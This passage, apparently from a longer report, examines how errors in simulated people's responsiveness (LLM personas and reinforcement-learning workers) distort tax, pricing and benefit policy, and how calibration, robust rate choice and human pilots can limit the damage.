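Suppose the planner makes the opposite mistake and uses an elasticity of 0.25 when the true value is 1.28. It then sets a flat tax of 80% instead of 44% and loses about 51% of the attainable revenue. The first mistake, setting 44% instead of 80%, loses about 29%.

The rates are 36 points apart in both cases, but people respond differently. When the true elasticity is 0.25, a rate of 44% is 45% lower than it should be, but people earn 29% more than they would at 80%, which makes up for part of the lost revenue. When the true elasticity is 1.28, a rate of 80% is 82% higher than it should be, and people earn 73% less than they would at 44%, because they respond strongly to keeping 20 cents of each dollar instead of 56.

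The two losses are equal in dollars: if both populations earn $100 per head under today's flat tax of 30%, each mistake costs the government $17 per head. Taxing the less responsive population at 44% raises $41.50 per head, compared with $58.50 at 80%. Taxing the more responsive one at 80% raises $16, compared with $33 at 44%.

Taxpayers fare very differently in the two cases, though. When the rate is too low, the less responsive people keep $53 per head instead of $15. When it is too high, the more responsive people keep $4 per head instead of $42. They also have more free time, but both they and the government end up with less money.

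A planner that cares about taxpayers' welfare takes this into account. Lockwood, Sial and Weinzierl (2020), in *Designing, not Checking, for Policy Robustness*, derive the best flat tax for a government that pays out the revenue in equal amounts:

t/(1 − t) = −Cov(g, y/ȳ)/e

Here y is a person's income, ȳ is average income and g is the person's welfare weight, scaled so the weights average 1. The covariance is negative when richer people have lower weights. The right-hand side equals (1 − G)/e, where G is the average weight on a dollar of earned income. If G is zero, the planner cares only about revenue and the formula reduces to the earlier one.

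With G at 0.5, the best flat tax is 67% for an elasticity of 0.25 and 28% for an elasticity of 1.28. Both rates are lower than before, but the gap between them is slightly larger. In the example with $100 per head, setting 28% when the right rate is 67% costs the equivalent of about $9, and setting 67% when the right rate is 28% costs about $17. (These figures count revenue in full and each dollar of taxpayers' well-being as 50 cents. Well-being here means after-tax income minus the discomfort of earning it, and the weights stay fixed.)

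Lockwood and colleagues find that uncertainty about the elasticity can justify a higher tax rate than the average elasticity would. One of their examples gives the elasticity a 70% chance of being 0.1 and a 30% chance of being 1.1, for an average of 0.4. If the goal is revenue and people again earn $100 per head under a 30% tax, a planner that used the average would set a flat tax of 71%, while one that maximised expected revenue would set 84%. The higher rate raises $16 per head instead of $27 if the elasticity is 1.1, but $73 instead of $65 if it is 0.1, which is more than twice as likely.

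Lockwood and colleagues' full calculation uses American incomes, a pilot survey of nine public finance economists, and welfare instead of revenue. Allowing for uncertainty raises the marginal rates on high incomes by 5 to 7 percentage points, but nine economists are too few to settle the size of this adjustment. Simulations face a bigger limitation because the calculation needs a sensible spread of possible elasticities, and a single simulated population gives only one.

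They also cite evidence that 0.25 may be too low over the long run. Giertz estimated elasticities of 0.78 to 1.46 over three to six years. By their calculation, some versions of a model in which taxes discourage new ideas imply values as high as 2.36. If the long-run elasticity were 0.87, a planner that used 0.25 would set a tax rate of 80% instead of 53% and raise 28% less revenue. A simulated worker that overreacts compared with short-run human estimates might therefore happen to give a better permanent tax rate, but nobody could know this from the simulation alone.

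### Taxes meant to reduce purchases

A city that taxes soft drinks may care more about consumption than revenue. Suppose it wants to cut purchases by 20%. With a constant elasticity ε, a price rise of r leaves sales at (1 + r)^−ε of their earlier level, so the city needs

r = 0.8^(−1/ε) − 1

If the city's planner uses 2.62, the average elasticity for a single brand, a price rise of about 9% seems to be enough. On a $2 bottle, that is a tax of 18 cents, assuming shops pass the whole tax on to customers. But if the elasticity for soft drinks as a whole is 1, that tax cuts purchases by only about 8%, and the city needs a price rise of 25%, or 50 cents a bottle, to meet its target.

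Simulated shoppers can also lead a planner to set the rate too high. In Kim and colleagues' simulated shopping trips, the elasticity for whole categories was 0.21. A planner who used this figure would nearly triple the price of the bottle, from $2 to $5.79. If the true elasticity were 1, purchases would then fall by 65%, more than three times as much as the city wanted.

If the city instead wanted buyers to pay for the harm each bottle does to other people, the right tax would depend much less on the elasticity. If that harm were 30 cents a bottle, the tax would be 30 cents whether the elasticity was 0.21 or 2.62, as long as the harm per bottle didn't depend on how much people drink. The city would have to measure the harm, and would need the elasticity only to forecast sales and revenue.

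### A seller's price

A seller who wants the most profit also needs an elasticity. If each unit costs c to supply and the elasticity is constant and above 1, the best price is

p = c · ε/(ε − 1)

A carton of juice that costs $1 to supply should sell for $1.62 if the elasticity is 2.62. When GPT-6 Luna played a shopper on a tight budget, its elasticity was 5.64, which would lower the price to $1.22. If real shoppers have an elasticity of 2.62, a seller who charges $1.22 loses 26% of the possible profit. If their elasticity is 5.64 and the seller charges $1.62, the loss is 43%.

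With an elasticity below 1, the formula gives no best price, because each price increase brings in more money from fewer sales and the seller should keep raising the price. Choi and colleagues' simulated buyers had an overall elasticity of 0.81. A planner that assumed this held at every price would pick the highest price it could, though real buyers would probably stop buying long before the price got that high.

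*LLM-SAA* (Baek, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested prices based on simulated buyers against real bids. The bids came from an earlier experiment in the Philippines, where people bid for cocoa products in auctions designed to reveal the most they would pay. Baek and colleagues asked language models what such buyers would pay, calculated the most profitable price from the answers, and worked out how much that price would have earned from the real bidders.

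Prices based on GPT-4o's answers did better than prices based on random amounts from the same range. This advantage became less reliable when each unit cost more to supply, because the seller then had to set the price precisely. In those cases, a small sample of real bids worked at least as well as GPT-4o's answers.

Most of the advantage came from the model's tendency, which people share, to name amounts ending in 0 or 5. If many buyers will pay at most 60 pesos, a seller can charge 60 and keep them all, but loses them at 61. Knowing where demand drops like this is useful even if the rest of the simulated demand curve is poor.

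The language model scored lower on this by standard statistical measures of similarity than by profit. In another test, the researchers used language models to choose which kinds of sushi to offer. By one common measure, GPT-4o's rankings were further from real people's preferences than random rankings were, but they led to better choices. The best way for a planner to check a simulated population is therefore to see how well decisions based on it work with real people.

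### Thresholds that seem too effective

Simulated people often react to thresholds that most real people ignore or can't easily avoid, although real demand can also drop sharply at a round price. In the notch experiment, the language-model subjects avoided the threshold more reliably than people did. Most real taxpayers in Pakistan who were just above a notch stayed there.

Suppose a city charges households an extra $20 a month if they use more than 400 units of electricity, and 1,000 households currently use slightly more. In a simulation, 95% of them cut back to the threshold, so the planner expects only 50 households to pay the charge. If only 40% of real households cut back, 600 pay. The city collects $12,000 a month instead of $1,000, mostly from people who didn't notice the threshold or couldn't easily use less. The planner would have left most of that burden out of its welfare calculation.

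A similar problem arises when simulated shoppers all switch brands at the same price. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers refused Coca-Cola whenever it cost more than its rival. Suppose a city wants to move people from sugary cola to diet cola, both priced at $2. If every simulated shopper follows the same rule, a one-cent tax on sugary cola would seem to end its sales, and a larger tax would seem to have no further effect. If real shoppers have an elasticity of 2.62, the one-cent tax would lower sales by only about 1.3%.

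The step can also prevent a planner from finding a useful tax. If sugary cola costs $1.80 and diet cola $2.00, taxes of 5, 10 and 15 cents don't change what these simulated shoppers buy. A planner that improves its policy through small changes would have no reason to continue, although a tax of 21 cents would make every shopper switch. Real shoppers would probably respond a little to each increase, so the planner could learn from small changes.

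### Entering and leaving work

A simulation can predict the right change in total hours worked but be wrong about whose hours change. This matters for benefits and work subsidies, because a government gains much more when someone takes a job than when someone who already has one works a little longer.

Suppose 600 of 1,000 single parents work, and each earns $2,000 a month. Each pays $400 in tax and gives up $600 in benefits, so working leaves them $1,000 better off. A new subsidy of 5% of earnings, or $100, raises that gain by 10%. With an extensive elasticity of 0.25, employment rises by 2.5%, so 15 more parents take jobs. Together they earn $30,000 a month, and the government gains $15,000 in taxes and saved benefits.

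In a simulation, the same $30,000 in extra earnings might come entirely from parents who already work and now put in 2.5% more hours. They have no benefits left to give up, so the government gains only the 20% tax on that $30,000, or $6,000. The subsidy costs $61,500 in both cases, so its net cost is $46,500 with the real parents and $55,500 with the simulated ones, even though total hours and earnings are the same.

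A planner using this simulation would undervalue the subsidy. It might also set the benefit for people without jobs too high, because nobody in the simulation leaves work when that benefit rises.

The opposite error can occur when simulated people take jobs too readily, as they may in Tanskanen's model of Finland. If 22 simulated parents took jobs instead of 15, the planner would expect a net cost of about $40,000 and might make the subsidy too generous. Comparing average hours would not reveal either error, so a planner that sets benefits needs separate checks on how many people work and how much they work.

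### Searching for the best rate

A planner that tests many policies on a simulator and picks the one with the highest score has a further problem beyond using a wrong elasticity in a formula. A policy may score well because it is good or because the simulator overestimates it. *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) shows that the chosen option will therefore tend to do worse than its estimate, even when the estimates of the individual options are right on average.

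Suppose an ordinary tax schedule would raise $50 per head, and each of nine unusual schedules would raise $47. The simulator's estimates are right on average but have random errors with a standard deviation of $2. The highest of the nine estimates for the unusual schedules will average about $50, so about half the time the planner will pick an unusual schedule and lose $3 per head.

The planner would pick the wrong schedule about 30% of the time with only three unusual schedules, and about 82% of the time with 99. With 99, the best-looking unusual schedule would be forecast to yield about $52 on average. Adding options makes the result worse and the forecast more optimistic. The gap between forecast and result shrinks when the true values of the options are further apart. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this pattern when they corrected some of the figures in their original paper.

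Robotics researchers have the same difficulty when they train a robot in a simulation and then use it in the real world. Muratore, Gienger and Peters (2019), in *Assessing Transferability from Simulation to Reality for Reinforcement Learning*, call it simulation optimisation bias and define it as

E[max Ĵₙ(θ)] − max J(θ) ≥ 0

Here θ is the settings of the robot's controller, J(θ) is the robot's average performance across all the physical conditions it might meet, and Ĵₙ(θ) is its average over n simulated sets of conditions. The best simulated score is on average at least as high as the best possible real score. A movement that relies on a mistake in the simulated physics may damage the robot in reality.

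As the number of simulated conditions grows, the bias tends to shrink because random errors average out. A tax planner can reduce random errors in the same way by testing each schedule on more simulated populations, but this doesn't correct an error that every population shares. If the designers gave every worker the wrong effort exponent, a thousand runs will estimate the wrong response very precisely.

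Shared errors can also lead a planner to choose bad policies. In DeBacker and Ghenis's survey, "about the same" covers any change in income of up to 2%. Suppose a planner raises an engineer's tax rate from 22% to 27%, then to 32% and 37%, and asks about her income after each step. If her elasticity is 0.25 and she answers accurately, she will say "about the same" every time, because her income falls by less than 2% at each step, although it falls by more than 5% in total. She would have reported a fall after a single increase to 37%, so a planner looking for the best simulated result would favour several small increases.

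*Fidelity Regret* (2026) compares a flawed simulator with an accurate one on design problems rather than taxes. The experiment used a score that is quick to compute to choose among a language model's proposals, then compared the chosen designs with two reference measures. One reference agreed with the score about the best design, and the shortfall from that design fell from 0.313 to 0.199 as the search intensified. When measured by the other reference, which disagreed with the score, the shortfall rose from 0.558 to 0.674. The proposals and the selection rule were the same in both cases, so the flaw in the score explains why more searching made the results worse.

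The shortfall also depended on the search method. When the model received its scores and revised its proposals, the average shortfall rose from 0.602 to 0.742 over five rounds. It did not generally rise when the model produced a batch of proposals without feedback and the researchers kept the best-scoring one. Planners trained by reinforcement learning get feedback throughout training, so they may be more likely to find a simulator's mistakes than a planner that tries a fixed list of rates.

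A closer fit to past data may not prevent this. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) points out that developers usually train a simulator to predict the next step accurately rather than to rank policies correctly. A simulator of taxpayers could predict next year's income very well under rates between 20% and 40% and still be badly wrong at 70%. A planner will choose 70% if the simulated results look better there.

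The same applies to planners that choose words instead of rates. Chen's simulated customers became interested in a sales pitch too easily, and he argues that a sales agent trained on them would learn to pitch too often. He did not train such an agent, but the argument is sound if the training rewards signs of interest.

### Whether simpler rules help

One response is to give the planner fewer choices. The planner in the AI Economist can choose any of 21 rates for each of seven income brackets, which allows about 1.8 billion schedules in a single tax year. A planner limited to a flat tax in the same steps has 21 possible schedules. This planner has far fewer chances to find a schedule that the simulator overestimates, and it can't create the pattern of high and low brackets that led the simulated builders to move income between years.

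Zheng and colleagues also tested a world that water divides into a resource-rich half and a resource-poor half. A planner pursuing equality and total income taxed incomes of 204 to 510 coins at a lower rate than incomes below 84 when the two most skilled builders started in the rich half, and at a higher rate when they started in the poor half. Zheng and colleagues consider this evidence that the planner adapts well, though they say the worlds are too complex for the schedules to be explained intuitively.

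The schedules may well be right for those maps. But if where two workers start can switch the planner between taxing the rich more and taxing them less, a mistake in the map could also change the schedule a lot. If nobody can explain the schedule, it is hard to tell whether the planner responded to a real feature of the map or to a mistake in it.

Lockwood and colleagues' calculations suggest that a smoother tax schedule is better than one with a separate rate for every cluster of incomes when the elasticity is uncertain. When their planner treats the elasticity as certain, its tax rates dip just below $50,000 and $100,000, where many people's incomes cluster. A lower rate there affects many people's incentives and loses little revenue from people with higher incomes. If the elasticity is uncertain, the planner can't be sure where incomes will cluster after a reform, and the dips shrink,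 though not in every version of the calculations.

The government still has to decide which simple rule to impose. In *Robustly Optimal Income Taxation*, Vairo (2025) finds that a planner should choose a progressive tax if it doesn't know workers' income opportunities and wants the best result in the worst case. In *Robust bounds on optimal tax progressivity*, Bhandari, Borovička and Yao (2024) find that if a planner even slightly doubts its estimate of how many very high earners there are, it should set a marginal rate of zero at the very top. A rule that rates must always rise with income would suit Vairo's planner but prevent the other from choosing its best policy.

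A simple rule also doesn't correct a wrong elasticity. The planner that set a flat tax of 44% instead of 80% chose only one number and had no random error in its estimates, but it still lost 29% of the revenue. If all the simulated people respond too strongly, a single flat rate will tend to be too low, just as seven separate rates would.

Saez's formula is a restricted rule when a designer adjusts only the elasticity to improve the results. In the AI Economist, an elasticity of 3 gave the best results by making up for the formula's other errors. A government that copied the adjusted formula would set a top rate of 18%. The measured elasticity would give 43%, and the midpoint of the human estimates would give 73%.

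## Calibrating simulated people and choosing rates that tolerate error

Designers can limit the damage from a wrong elasticity by making the simulated people respond more like real ones, or by choosing a rate that does reasonably well even if real people respond differently. The first approach helps only if the simulated people stay realistic under a policy nobody has tried, and most of the available tests don't check this.

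### Setting a utility parameter

For reinforcement-learning workers, calibration can be as simple as changing one number. In Zheng and colleagues' one-step economy, an effort exponent of δ gives an elasticity of 1/(δ − 1). To get a target elasticity e, the designers would therefore set

δ = 1 + 1/e

An exponent of 4 would match the 0.33 that Chetty estimated for hours, and an exponent of 5 would give 0.25.

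Gather-Trade-Build takes more work to calibrate because limited materials and trade also affect how its workers respond to taxes. In theory, their elasticity would be 0.25 if the disutility of a year's effort rose as effort to the power 3.85. In practice, the designers would have to train the workers, vary the tax, measure the response, adjust the exponent and repeat until the measured elasticity reached the target.

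One exponent can't match every human response, though. In utility functions of this kind, the elasticity of hours is 1/(δ − 1) for a temporary wage change and, leaving out the effect of being richer, 1/(δ − 1 + η) for a lasting one. The lasting response can't be larger unless η is negative, which would mean that people value extra money more as they get richer. But the human estimates are about 0.2 for a temporary change and 0.33 for a lasting one. One likely reason is that Chetty adjusted his estimate for frictions, while the 0.2 estimate is based on what people do despite them. A simulation needs to include frictions to match both figures.

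Designers could, for example, assign each simulated worker a dollar amount for how unpleasant it is to change hours. The engineer from the earlier examples loses about $38 a year by ignoring a five-point tax rise and about $160 by ignoring a ten-point rise. If changing her hours is as unpleasant as losing $100 a year, she will ignore the smaller rise and respond to the larger one. To set these amounts, designers need data on at least two reforms of different sizes. With data on only one, they can't distinguish people who barely care about taxes from people who care but find it hard to adjust.

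People also take time to respond. If a random quarter of workers reconsider their hours each year, a population with an underlying elasticity of 0.33 will show only 0.08 after one year and 0.19 after three. A designer who raised the effort exponent to match the one-year figure would make the permanent response far too small.

Whether people work depends on another parameter, the fixed cost of having a job, which includes childcare and commuting. In the earlier example, 600 of 1,000 single parents work, and working leaves them $1,000 a month better off before fixed costs. Suppose the designers spread fixed costs evenly, so that 600 parents have costs below $1,000 and another 60 have costs between $1,000 and $1,100. A $100 subsidy then brings all 60 into work, for an extensive elasticity of 1. For an elasticity of 0.25, only 15 parents should have costs in that range. Employment starts at 60%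 in both cases, so matching it doesn't determine how many people will respond to the subsidy.

Designers can also add motives to the utility function. *Social preferences in the public goods game* describes reinforcement-learning agents whose utility combines several weighted motives. In a game where players contribute to a shared fund, the agents reproduced human behaviour in three settings with different rules for punishing other players. Matching all three with one set of weights would be better evidence that the agents respond to policy as people do than matching only one, because changing the punishment rules is a small policy change. A similar test for a tax simulator would fit the simulated workers to two reforms and predict their response to a third.

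### A fitted correction for simulated demand

A language model has no effort exponent to adjust, but researchers can correct its answers. Huang and Wang (2026), in *LLM-Powered Virtual Population for Demand Simulation and Pricing*, did this with online sales of 100 kinds of H&M trousers. They grouped past customers by age, shopping habits and typical spending, and made the 50 largest groups into personas. They gave GPT-5-mini each persona, a product's description and photograph, and a list of prices, and asked how likely the person was to buy at each price.

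In one example, the model gave a young, frequent customer a 95% chance of buying a pair of jeans at $11.99 and a 64% chance at $19.99. Few people who look at a product buy it, so these probabilities are much too high. Huang and Wang correct a probability q to a new value q′ with

ln[q′/(1 − q′)] = a + b · ln[q/(1 − q)]

The number a shifts all the probabilities up or down, and b widens or narrows the differences between them. The researchers estimate both from past sales, along with the share of each persona among the people who see a product. They also include a persona who never buys anything.

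The price response depends heavily on which part of the correction lowers the purchase probabilities. In the jeans example, the original answers imply an elasticity of about 0.8. If 90% of visitors never buy, the probabilities fall to 9.5% and 6.4%, and the elasticity stays the same. If the model instead sets a to −5 and leaves b at 1, the probabilities fall to 11% and 1.2%, and the elasticity rises to 4.4. Lowering b to 0.5 as well brings the elasticity to 2.3. (These settings are illustrations, not the fitted values.) Average sales alone don't show which correction is right, so fitting the model requires sales at several prices.

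The H&M data do include several prices for each product, but the shop didn't set them at random. If it marks down trousers that aren't selling, low prices will coincide with weak demand, and the fitted response to price will be too small. The data also leave out days when a product sold nothing at a given price. Huang and Wang correct for the missing days, but that doesn't separate the effect of a price from the shop's reasons for choosing it.

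They fitted the model to 60 products and tested it on the other 40, using ten random splits. The correction reduced a standard measure of forecast error from 1.00 to 0.94, compared with 0.99 for a statistical model using numerical summaries of the same text and images. The average error in daily sales fell from 1.44 items to 1.38, a modest but useful improvement.

The correction also requires b to be positive, so it assumes that the language model ranks purchases in the right order. Gui and Toubia's simulated shoppers became more likely to buy as very low prices rose, which a positive b cannot reverse. Their method of describing the experiment to the model would have to fix that order before this correction could adjust the size of the shoppers' response to price.

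Huang and Wang also report that fewer than three sales observations per product were enough to choose prices that earned over 90% of the best possible revenue. But they had no record of what H&M would have sold at other prices, so they used a fitted version of their own model as the truth. The result shows that the method needs little data if its assumptions are right. A shop would have to try the recommended prices to test those assumptions.

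### Training on purchases and pension choices

Wu, Liu and Deng (2026), in *MALLES*, trained the language model itself further on purchase records from 119,252 customers across 3,361 product categories, hoping that what it learned about one category would carry over to others. Given a customer's purchase history, the competing products and their prices, the model predicts which product the customer will choose and how many units they will buy.

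The basic version chose the right product in 70% of 1,000 test cases, and adding average market responses from previous months raised this to 77.5%. Training on records from other categories also helped. For home-cleaning products, a model trained only on general instructions chose correctly 24% of the time. Training on all categories raised this to 55%, close to the 60% from training on home-cleaning records alone.

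Wu and colleagues say the training teaches the model price elasticity, but they don't report an elasticity. Even a model that ignores prices can easily use past purchases to predict what a customer who always buys the same detergent will buy. The fine-tuned models in HouseholdBench had a similar weakness.

One part of the training could even weaken the price response. To make answers more stable, Wu and colleagues penalise the model when its decision changes after a small change in its input, such as a small price change. Real shoppers sometimes buy less after a small price rise, so this penalty could discourage the behaviour a planner needs to measure. Another part of the training directs the model's attention towards prices, which may offset this. Raising one product's price by 5%, 10% and 20% in the prompt and recording the predicted sales would show which effect is stronger.

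In *Can Large Language Models Anticipate Behavioral Responses to Social Policies?*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) used economic estimates to decide which facts their prompt would emphasise. They studied Chinese workers without standard employment, who can choose a cheap basic pension, a more generous one that costs them more, or no pension. The researchers first used probit regressions, a statistical method for yes-or-no outcomes, to estimate how much income, assets, family pensions and past contributions affect these choices.

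One of these facts is the burden of the cheapest pension, which is the province's minimum contribution divided by the largest of the worker's income, household income per person and household net wealth per person. The researchers treat the basic pension as affordable if its burden is below 1%, and the better pension if its burden is below 25%. Adding this information to the prompt cut the errors of Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 from 468 to 246 in a test of 2,350 workers.

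Li and colleagues then had Claude explain its predictions. When a prediction was wrong, they gave Claude the right answer and had it write a new explanation. They trained a smaller model from the Qwen family on these explanations. On the test workers, the smaller model scored 0.93 on a combined accuracy measure where 1 is perfect. On four other Chinese surveys, which used different questions and samples, it averaged 0.75.

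This method has an advantage for policy work because a change in the minimum contribution changes the prompt. But most of the accuracy could come from other information in the prompt, such as whether people have contributed before and for how many years. Someone with 14 uninterrupted years of contributions will probably continue under many different rules.

The affordability cut-offs could also distort the response. In one published case, the basic pension's burden is 0.03%, so even a tenfold increase in the contribution would leave it affordable by the researchers' definition. A worker whose burden rises from 0.9% to 1.1% crosses the 1% cut-off, though the increase hardly matters to most people. In the survey data, the burdens of people with and without the basic pension overlap heavily, so there is little reason to expect enrolment to change sharply at 1%. Li and colleagues leave systematic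 tests of policy changes to future work. A good first test would be to predict enrolment before and after a province changed its minimum contribution, using a change not used in training.

### Imitating human players

Two studies from Google DeepMind come closer to testing simulated people under new policies. In *Human-centred mechanism design with Democratic AI* (Koster, Balaguer and colleagues, 2022), groups of four people played an online investment game for ten rounds. In each round, players received coins and decided how many to put into a shared fund. The game multiplied the fund by 1.6 and divided it among the players under a rule chosen by a planner. In most groups, one player received 10 coins a round and the others fewer.

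If the planner divides the fund equally, a player who contributes a coin gets back only 0.4 of a coin, so everyone has a reason to let the others contribute. If the planner ignores the richest player, that player may stop contributing, which would shrink the fund. So the planner has to predict how its rule will affect people's contributions, much as a tax planner has to predict how a tax will affect people's incomes.

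The researchers trained neural networks on several thousand earlier players to predict each person's next contribution from the game so far. A separate formula predicted how players would vote between two rules, based on how much each rule paid them relative to the coins they started with. The researchers then used reinforcement learning to train the planner to win these imitation players' votes. The planner rewarded people for contributing a large share of what they had, even if they had little, and gave almost nothing to people who contributed less than about half.

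The researchers tested the planner's rule on new groups of people, who played under it and a rival rule and then voted between the two. The planner's rule won 66% of votes against equal shares and 61% against returns in proportion to contributions. The closest rival, which paid people according to the share of their own coins they contributed, won 45% of votes. That rival did about as well as the planner's rule when the starting inequality was greatest.

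Koster and colleagues also trained the same planner on rational players, which had learned to maximise their own earnings. This planner paid mainly the three poorer players. When real people played under its rule, the richest player quickly stopped contributing, which left less for everyone, including the poorer players. Of 736 people who tried both rules, 57% preferred the one from the planner trained on imitation players.

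This is unusually direct evidence that the choice of simulated people matters, because the game and planner were the same and real people judged the results. But when all players started with 10 coins, the two rules performed nearly identically, so simulated rational players were good enough for that version. The AI Economist's trial with human players had no such comparison, because its planner trained only on workers who maximised the designers' utility function.

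The later study, *Deep reinforcement learning can promote sustainable human behaviour* (Koster, Pîslar and colleagues, 2025), used a game in which each round's decisions affect later rounds. A planner hands out resources from a pool of 200 units, and players choose how much to keep and how much to return. Returned units grow by 40%, but the pool can't exceed 200, and the game ends if it runs out. Equal sharing encouraged people to keep everything, while giving in proportion to past returns permanently excluded anyone who once returned nothing.

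The researchers first recorded several hundred human games under random mixtures of these two rules and trained networks to imitate the players. A planner trained on the imitators learned to exclude players who returned little, but usually only for a few rounds. With new human players, the planner produced about 150% more surplus than the best of the simpler rules. Simulations with the imitators had closely predicted both the total surplus and how equally players shared it.

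Koster and colleagues then designed a simpler rule that shares more equally as the pool fills. It gives equal sharing a weight of (R/200)²², where R is the size of the pool, so the weight is only about 10% when the pool is 90% full. The imitators had not seen this rule in training, but they again predicted the human results accurately. Human players found the rule fairer and easier to understand than the trained planner.

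Unlike the other methods, this one was tested on predicting behaviour under a new rule. The test was fairly easy, though, because in any single round the simple rule mixes equal and proportional sharing, and the training data covered many such mixtures. The trained planner's rule was less like the training data, so the imitators' success with it is more impressive.

Taxpayers would be much harder to imitate. The researchers could assign rules at random and watch people respond within minutes, while a government has only a few past reforms to learn from, and it chose them for reasons connected to the economy. A network trained on tax returns might mostly learn that next year's income resembles this year's. Unlike a reinforcement-learning worker, an imitator also doesn't work out its best response to an unfamiliar tax. The players in both studies were online volunteers from the UK and the US,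 playing for small amounts of money. Koster and colleagues say their results don't guarantee that similar rules would work in more complex settings.

### A rate that tolerates error

If calibration leaves the elasticity uncertain, a planner can look for a rate that does reasonably well across a range of values. In the earlier flat-tax example, the best rate was 80% for an elasticity of 0.25 and 44% for 1.28. Setting the rate at 44% when the elasticity was 0.25 lost 29% of the possible revenue, and setting it at 80% when the elasticity was 1.28 lost 51%.

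A tax of 60% does much better in the worst case. If revenue is proportional to t(1 − t)^e, then at an elasticity of 0.25 the tax raises 0.6 × 0.4^0.25 = 0.477, which is 11% less than the 0.535 raised at the best rate. At an elasticity of 1.28, it raises 0.186, also 11% less than the best rate's 0.209. The loss is smaller for any elasticity between the two.

Decision theorists call this approach minimax regret, because it minimises the largest possible loss from not having chosen the best option. For a range from e₁ to e₂, the two losses are equal when

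1 − t = (R₂/R₁)^(1/(e₂ − e₁))

where R₁ and R₂ are the highest possible values of t(1 − t)^e at each end of the range. This formula compares percentage losses. A planner that compared losses in dollars would choose about 62% if both populations earned the same under today's flat tax of 30%.

Maximising expected revenue can lead to a very different rate, depending on how likely the planner thinks each elasticity is. If it thinks the two are equally likely, the best tax is also about 62%, but if it gives 0.25 a 90% chance, it will choose about 78%. That rate loses almost nothing if the elasticity is 0.25, but it loses 46% of the possible revenue if the elasticity is 1.28. The cautious 60% rate avoids this loss but lowers expected revenue by about 8%. Maximising expected revenue makes better use of a government's probabilities when it trusts them, but the cautious rate is easier to defend when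 the government has little idea how likely each elasticity is.

The objection to the cautious rate is that someone has to choose the range, and the choice largely determines the answer.

| Range of elasticities | Source of the range | Cautious flat rate | Largest loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12 to 0.40 | Saez and colleagues' judgement | 80% | 3% |
| 0.07 to 0.89 | Common study designs in Neisser | 72% | 15% |
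| 0.25 to 1.28 | Human midpoint and GPT-4o-mini | 60% | 11% |
| 0.25 to 3 | Human midpoint and the best-performing value in the AI Economist | 45% | 28% |

Including a doubtful simulation can therefore reduce revenue. If real people have an elasticity of 0.25, adding GPT-4o-mini's elasticity of 1.28 to the range lowers the tax rate from 80% to 60% and loses 11% of the revenue. A planner should include a value only if there is evidence that real people might respond that way. The long-run human estimates above 1 are a better reason to consider 1.28 than the language model's answers.

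Designers can apply the same idea inside a simulation by training several populations with different elasticities. In the one-step economy, effort exponents from 1.78 to 5 would cover the range of elasticities from 1.28 down to 0.25. The planner would then choose the policy with the smallest worst-case loss across these populations. This protects the planner from giving every worker the same wrong exponent, but not from a response that none of the populations can make, such as moving income into another year.

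### Piloting with people

A pilot can narrow the range. A government might give a randomly chosen group a lower tax rate for a year and compare their incomes with those of a similar group. Suppose the lower rate raises the share of income they keep by 10%, and people's income growth normally varies with a standard deviation of 30 percentage points. With about 1,150 people in each group, the margin of error on the elasticity would be about 0.25. Reducing it to 0.1 would take about 7,200 per group. Doubling the tax change would cut that to about 1,800 per group, but a larger change may also overcome more of the frictions that keep people from responding, and so produce a different elasticity.

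If the pilot found an elasticity of 0.4, with a 95% interval from 0.1 to 0.7, the government could reject 1.28 as an estimate of the short-run response. With that interval as the new range, the cautious tax rises from 60% to 74%. The pilot is also a fair test of the simulator if the designers record the simulator's forecast beforehand. They can then adjust the simulated people, choose a new rate and test again. Koster and colleagues followed this cycle when they retrained their imitation players on data from 453 more groups. The new planner produced more surplus than the simple rule but shared it less equally.

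Short pilots can overstate both the benefits and the harms of a policy. Montero-Porras, Suchon and colleagues (2025), in *From self-interest to collective action*, tested defaults in a game where people take from a shared resource. At first, people took less when the default encouraged restraint and more when it encouraged taking. Both effects faded until behaviour matched that of a group without a default, and the effect of the restraint default faded faster. Ending the test early would have made the restraint default look useful, even though its benefit did not last.

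By contrast, when Koster and colleagues had groups play three games in a row, the surplus grew from the first game to the third under the retrained planner but shrank under proportional sharing. Measuring only the first game would have understated the planner's advantage.

Tax pilots have another problem because people know the lower rate will end. They may move income into the pilot year, which exaggerates the response, or decide a career change isn't worthwhile, which understates the response. If a pilot led to the 74% tax and the elasticity later grew to 0.87, the government would lose about 17% of the revenue it could raise, so it should keep measuring people's response after it adopts the policy.

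A small pilot also leaves wages and prices almost unchanged. If one taxpayer in a thousand took part, employers and suppliers would still deal mainly with people outside the pilot, so it would miss most of an effect like the one the best builder's tax had on suppliers in Gather-Trade-Build. Introducing the policy in whole towns at different times would capture more of these effects, though people could still work or shop in the next town.

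### Responses to check before using a rate

Before anyone uses a simulator's recommended rate, its simulated people should reproduce the human responses that matter for that policy:

- how much reported income changes after a small tax reform and after a large one, with similar deductions and enforcement
- how many people start or stop working, measured separately from changes in hours
- how responses to a temporary change differ from responses to a lasting one, both in the first year and later
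- how many people stay just above a threshold even though they would gain by moving below it
- how much sales change when one brand's price changes and when a whole category's prices change, for both increases and cuts
- how widely responses vary between people, including those with low and high incomes
- how people responded to at least one real reform or price change that the designers didn't use to build or adjust the simulator
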